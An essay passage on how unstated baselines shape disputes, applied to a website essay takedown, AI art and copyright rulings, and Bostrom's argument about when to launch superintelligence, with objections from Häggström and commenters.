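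A commenter doubted that the two sides had been measuring the same thing. Sabien was counting how much wisdom the site contained, which fell but stayed well above zero. The administrators, the commenter guessed, were counting betrayals of the expectation that posts would stay up, which rose from zero. If so, each side had its own scale with a fairly natural zero, and nobody had moved the zero on a shared scale. The commenter also suggested that nobody can set a zero point without a clear scale and units.

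A serious objection is that "no broken promises" is a real zero point that nobody has to invent. Moving the zero point doesn't address a complaint about a breach, because the promise is still broken, however much goodwill there is. But the concept can be useful even here, because someone may take it for granted that there was a promise.

Sabien replied that he had taken the administrators' view into account at the time and could have stated it well enough to earn at least a C+ from them.

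One of the administrators then gave his own version, which was close to the commenter's guess. He allowed that he might also have done what Sabien described. But his main complaint was that he had thought Sabien was committed to building a shared project and that others could safely build on his work, and he believed Sabien had meant people to think so. He accepted that authors may generally take their essays down, but he questioned whether someone who does so can still count as a reliable contributor.

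Sabien conceded that both of them had assumed a zero without declaring it. He said he had made the commitment, but that it depended on the site doing its part, a condition he never thought he would need to state. In his view, the trust had broken before he removed anything, and he compared this to a marriage in which the person who leaves isn't the one who ended it. They were now disagreeing about the terms of an unwritten agreement and who had broken it first. That is a more useful argument than one about the size of the damage, because each of them could now say what he had expected and why.

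### What could justify a shared zero point

The same administrator later reviewed Sabien's essay. He agreed that people don't notice zero points being set and that there is something manipulative about setting them. But he thought cultures probably need zero points, because people need "relatively simple structures" they can rely on. He hoped someone would write a follow-up that reconciled the two ideas.

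He has a point, since two people who share an apartment can't renegotiate what "clean" means every evening, and a company can't renegotiate every salary each month. Sabien's advice to name the zero point is best kept for cases where people disagree. But if a culture's zero points are useful partly because nobody argues about them, people need a way to defend one when someone does object.

Agreeing on a baseline in advance is the simplest defence. If the engineer's contract had tied pay to location, there would be little left to argue about. No such agreement exists in Sabien's example of the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A, yet some people say that anyone who still eats there hates gay people. Sabien, who often goes there with his male partner, compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all join in, while any of them can catch a rabbit alone.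 He is open to joining a boycott if someone makes the case for one, but in his view people who eat there haven't deserted a boycott that nobody has agreed to.

Reasonable reliance can justify a zero point where there was no agreement. If one person encourages another to count on something, and the other makes plans around it, then withdrawing it is a harm and not only the end of a benefit. The administrator made this argument about the essays. The argument requires the encouragement as well as the plans, because a slave owner may have arranged his whole life around unpaid labour and still have no claim to it.

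A right can override both custom and reliance, so the slave's complaint about the beatings is valid no matter how long they have gone on. But people can assume rights tacitly, as they can anything else. Sabien's example is a strand of incel writing, by men who can't find a sexual partner, which holds that everyone deserves sex and that somebody is therefore to blame when a man goes without. Most people can agree that this loneliness is very bad, even exactly as bad as these men say, without thinking that anyone has taken something from them, because suffering from the lack of something doesn't show that a person had a right to it.

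In the Oklahoma case there was no agreement about location, so a right to San Francisco pay would be hard to establish. The engineer's best argument is reliance, since the company kept paying the extra money through a year in which nobody needed to live near the office. The engineer would have had little to rely on if the company had announced in 2020 that pay would follow location, but the company's case for the cut is much weaker if it said nothing until after the move.

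## Rival defaults in arguments about AI

*Setting the Zero Point* uses the complaint that AI art harms artists as one of its examples. Programs such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion turn a short description into a picture. Someone who might have paid the illustrator Seb McKinnon hundreds or thousands of dollars for a battle scene can now get one in his style almost free, while McKinnon gets nothing. Artists whom nobody imitates may also lose the reasonable prospect of a living they had when they chose the career, because art in general is becoming cheap and plentiful.

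Sabien thinks the policy question is how far to treat expected income as money already in someone's pocket. If we treat it that way, taking it from artists resembles taking cash from their wallets, perhaps at a discount. If we don't, the artists have had bad luck, like coal miners when clean energy arrives. He complains that people rarely argue about this, and instead assume an answer and treat anyone who disagrees as heartless or naive.

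In American law, one test of whether copying counts as fair use is its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed within days of each other about what counts as harm to that market. Both cases involved authors suing AI companies that had copied their books to train language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that copyright law doesn't protect authors from competition by new works that copy nothing of theirs. He compared their complaint to objecting when schools teach children to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison, because one person with a language model can produce a huge number of competing works. He thought that flooding a market in this way could count as harm even if no output copied a book. Meta won anyway, because the authors had offered almost no evidence that their own books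 faced this harm.

Neither ruling binds other courts. The judges disagreed about whether the law gives authors any claim to the sales they might lose to a model, rather than about whether a model could reduce authors' sales. Even Chhabria's theory depends on the company having copied the books. If a company trained a model only on books that were out of copyright, and the model lowered the price of new novels just as much, the novelists would lose the same income but have no copyright case. Copyright also doesn't protect a style, so McKinnon couldn't stop a human painter from imitating his.

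### Forty years or 1,400

A similar question about goods that haven't arrived yet comes up in the dispute over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Some critics compare building it to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) says it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom is best known for his work on the danger of human extinction, so some of his admirers were surprised that he argued a large risk of it might be worth taking.

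His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, a figure he gets by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of roughly 73 and rounding. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. The average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

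Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years, taking the average from 40 to 60, the highest risk that would still raise life expectancy would be 33 percent. If those years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67 percent.

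The 97 percent figure alarmed many readers. Bostrom replied in the comments on his LessWrong post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading. He had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to answer people who claimed or hinted that even a modest AI risk must shorten our lives. The model doesn't account for who would get the extra years. It also gives year 1,390 the same value as year 41, though few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it.

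The calculation needs no zero point because it only compares two outcomes. At a 10 percent risk, for example, launching gives an average of 1,260 years and never launching gives 40.

| Where someone puts the zero | Never launching | Launching at 10% risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate death | 40 | 1,260 | 1,220 |
| Life expectancy without superintelligence | 0 | 1,220 | 1,220 |
| Life expectancy after a successful launch | -1,360 | -140 | 1,220 |

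In the second row, never launching counts as no loss to anyone. In the third, it counts as a catastrophe in which the average person loses 1,360 years. Both rows describe the same choice, and launching is better by the same margin in both.

Changing what counts can alter the answer, though. In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about eight months, with an average life expectancy of 1,120 years. A commenter calculated that people willing to give up 10 percent of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years, leaving them with an average of 1,008 years.

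### Roulette or surgery

In Russian roulette, anyone who declines to play is safe. The zero point is an ordinary healthy life, and pulling the trigger can only make things worse. Bostrom's patient has severe heart disease, so refusing the operation is dangerous too. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and says we aren't choosing between a risky venture and a "risk-free baseline".

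He's right about that, but the comparison with surgery also adds a zero point that the calculation didn't need. In that comparison, ordinary ageing is a medical emergency, and a life that ends at 80 is a failure to cure someone. Many people don't see it that way. One commenter observed that societies don't prioritise extreme longevity, and often regard the wish for it as a neurotic desire of the selfish rich.

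The calculation also doesn't favor surgery over Russian roulette, because it depends on the odds and the years of life at stake, not on whether the gamble looks like medicine. Suppose someone with 40 years left can play with one bullet in six chambers, and will live another 1,400 years if they survive. Their life expectancy from playing is 5/6 × 1,400, or about 1,167 years, so the simple model implies they should play. Most people would probably find that much less appealing than an operation with the same odds.

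This isn't a dark art by Sabien's test, because Bostrom argues openly for his comparison. But a commenter complained that he states it without conditions, although his analysis counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom acknowledges this limit in the paper, but the line about surgery is the first sentence of the abstract and is easy to repeat without the limit.

The patient is a poor stand-in for humanity in other ways too. A failed operation kills one person, whereas a failure with AI would kill everybody, including those who didn't want the operation, and prevent all later generations from existing. Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis in effect lets a social planner decide when to operate and ignores the patient's own preferences. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the tradeoffs can help them do so.

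In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes this objection much more forcefully. He names Bostrom as one of the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, and he agrees that a well-behaved superintelligence could probably extend life radically. But he objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and, for the most part, only their well-being, not what they want. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another, but argues that it mostly cancels out because those we care about usually care about us in return. This argument leaves out anyone who, like Häggström, cares about people not yet born.

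He guesses that if we asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, they would reject even 1 percent and think we were crazy to ask. He offers no survey, but the guess is reasonable, and telling such people that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalistic.

Häggström's most serious charge is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants agreement from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's own comparison to surgery makes the omission more glaring, because surgeons need a patient's consent even when an operation is clearly in the patient's interest. Häggström also expects Bostrom to disown the policy by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. That seems too harsh, since philosophers often examine views they don't fully hold, and Bostrom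 says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But Häggström has a point that an author is responsible for which view he examines first.

### A grave harm or a foregone benefit

Others think Bostrom doesn't go far enough. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defends faster AI development largely because he expects it to bring enormous benefits to billions of people alive today, including faster medical progress. A commenter on Bostrom's paper made much the same case, arguing that a pause would probably "cause grave harm" to billions of people by delaying that progress. Another commenter objected that delayed medical progress is only a foregone benefit.

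The accelerationist replied with an example in which someone has cancer and another person stops the cure from being developed in time. The patient dies, whatever anyone calls the intervention. This argument relies on the counterfactual account of harm.

The objector responded by pointing to other people who affect whether a cure arrives, such as a scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered it, or a government agency that turns down her grant. Patients may be angry at either, but they don't sue them as they do the factory that gave them cancer. The accelerationist answered that the scientist only declines to help, while a government that enforces a pause blocks other people from helping, which makes it more like someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head.

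The objector agreed that the gunman harms the patient, but denied that this is because the gunman uses force. A surgeon who walks out halfway through the operation harms the patient too. And forcing the scientist to retire harms her, but not the people her discoveries would have helped.

Both of them are partly right. The surgeon who walks out has taken on a patient who now relies on her, while nobody has a comparable claim on the scientist. But the accelerationist is right that blocking a rescue is usually worse than not attempting one. If a man throws a rope to a drowning swimmer and a bystander cuts it, the bystander can't defend himself by saying that the water killed the swimmer.

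The objector then conceded that a death is a harm, but said that the disease was responsible, not the regulators. Saying that a pause "causes grave harm" holds its supporters to a higher standard, because people demand a stronger justification for hurting someone than for failing to help. The objector suggested saying instead that a pause has a cost in human lives. That wording still compares the pause with a world where development goes ahead, but it doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The objector noted that Bostrom's paper refers to costs rather than harms.

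That is a good suggestion, and it also shows where the surgeon example falls short. Suppose the operation had a one-in-ten chance of blowing up the hospital. The patient would still die if the police stopped it, but few people would compare the police to the gunman. A patient has a claim to be left alone with a willing surgeon, but not to put everyone else in the building at risk. The accelerationist freely admitted that the case for speeding up AI depends in large part on the risk being low. If so, the word "harm" can't settle the argument, because whether it applies depends on the size of the risk.

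A commenter asked Bostrom about a deal that would certainly kill 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, which is more than 40, so the simple model favors this deal too. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat going out and killing people differently from "allowing technological progress to continue". Perhaps there are, but the people who launch a superintelligence can be responsible for the risk they impose on others. By describing the launch as something the rest of us merely allow, Bostrom treats development as what happens when nobody acts.

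### Three things "default" can mean

People on both sides of the dispute appeal to a default, but "default" can mean a forecast, a rule about who must prove their case, or a claim about what people owe each other.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute used "default" as a forecast in a 2025 research agenda, which warned that the default trajectory of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe. The forecast is about what will happen if companies and governments carry on roughly as they are. It can be supported or weakened by evidence, such as whether methods for controlling AI keep working as systems become more capable. Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens would leave no chance to act on the forecast, but people who predict it should also expect some things to happen earlier, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong.

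Bostrom's figure of 40 years is also a forecast, and it assumes that no other route to a much longer life will open up. Commenters proposed both ordinary ageing research and cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom grants that it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching if people became confident that better medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. One commenter complained that he models the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint is fair, since a good estimate could move the best launch date by decades.

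A rule about the burden of proof determines who has to give reasons and who gets their way if the reasons are inconclusive. Some opponents of a pause argue that since governments don't pause most new technologies, anyone who wants to pause AI must make the case for it. Häggström puts the burden on developers. In a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, he insisted on informed consent, so the people who want to build superintelligence would have to persuade everyone else. A commenter on Bostrom's paper wanted a pause to last until there was a global consensus either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking.

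Suppose nobody can tell whether the risk of extinction is 1 percent or 50 percent. Development continues under the first rule and stops under Häggström's, although the evidence is the same. There is precedent for both rules. Governments let companies sell new phones fairly freely, but require drug companies to show first that a new medicine is safe and effective. Much of the argument is about whether superintelligence is more like a phone or a medicine.

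A better way to choose a rule is to ask which mistake would be worse. Launching too early could kill everyone, which nobody could undo. Pausing for too long would leave people to die of diseases that AI might have cured. Opponents of a pause also fear that enforcing it worldwide would require powers that could lead to permanent tyranny. These serious arguments depend on judgements about risk, freedom and legitimate authority that we can't settle by forecasting.

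It's easy to slide from a forecast to a rule without noticing. "By default, AI kills everyone" is a forecast and "by default, people may build what they like" is a rule, so both could be true even though they sound contradictory. Someone who concludes from the forecast that developers must prove their systems safe needs a further premise, such as that nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their agreement. Most people would accept something like that, but it's a moral premise, and a speaker should state it.

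The third kind of default, found in both the pause debate and the debate over AI art, is a claim about what people already have a right to. Artists count on future income and patients on a future cure, so in each case someone can say that the good was on its way and that whoever stopped it has taken it. A person who dismisses the artists' losses but accuses supporters of a pause of robbing patients needs to explain the difference. They might say that lives matter more than incomes, or that competition takes customers whom no artist owned, while a ban stops willing people from helping each other. Someone who sides with the artists but dismisses the patients also needs to explain the difference. They might point out that artists planned careers around that income, whereas most patients haven't yet relied on a cure that nobody has discovered.
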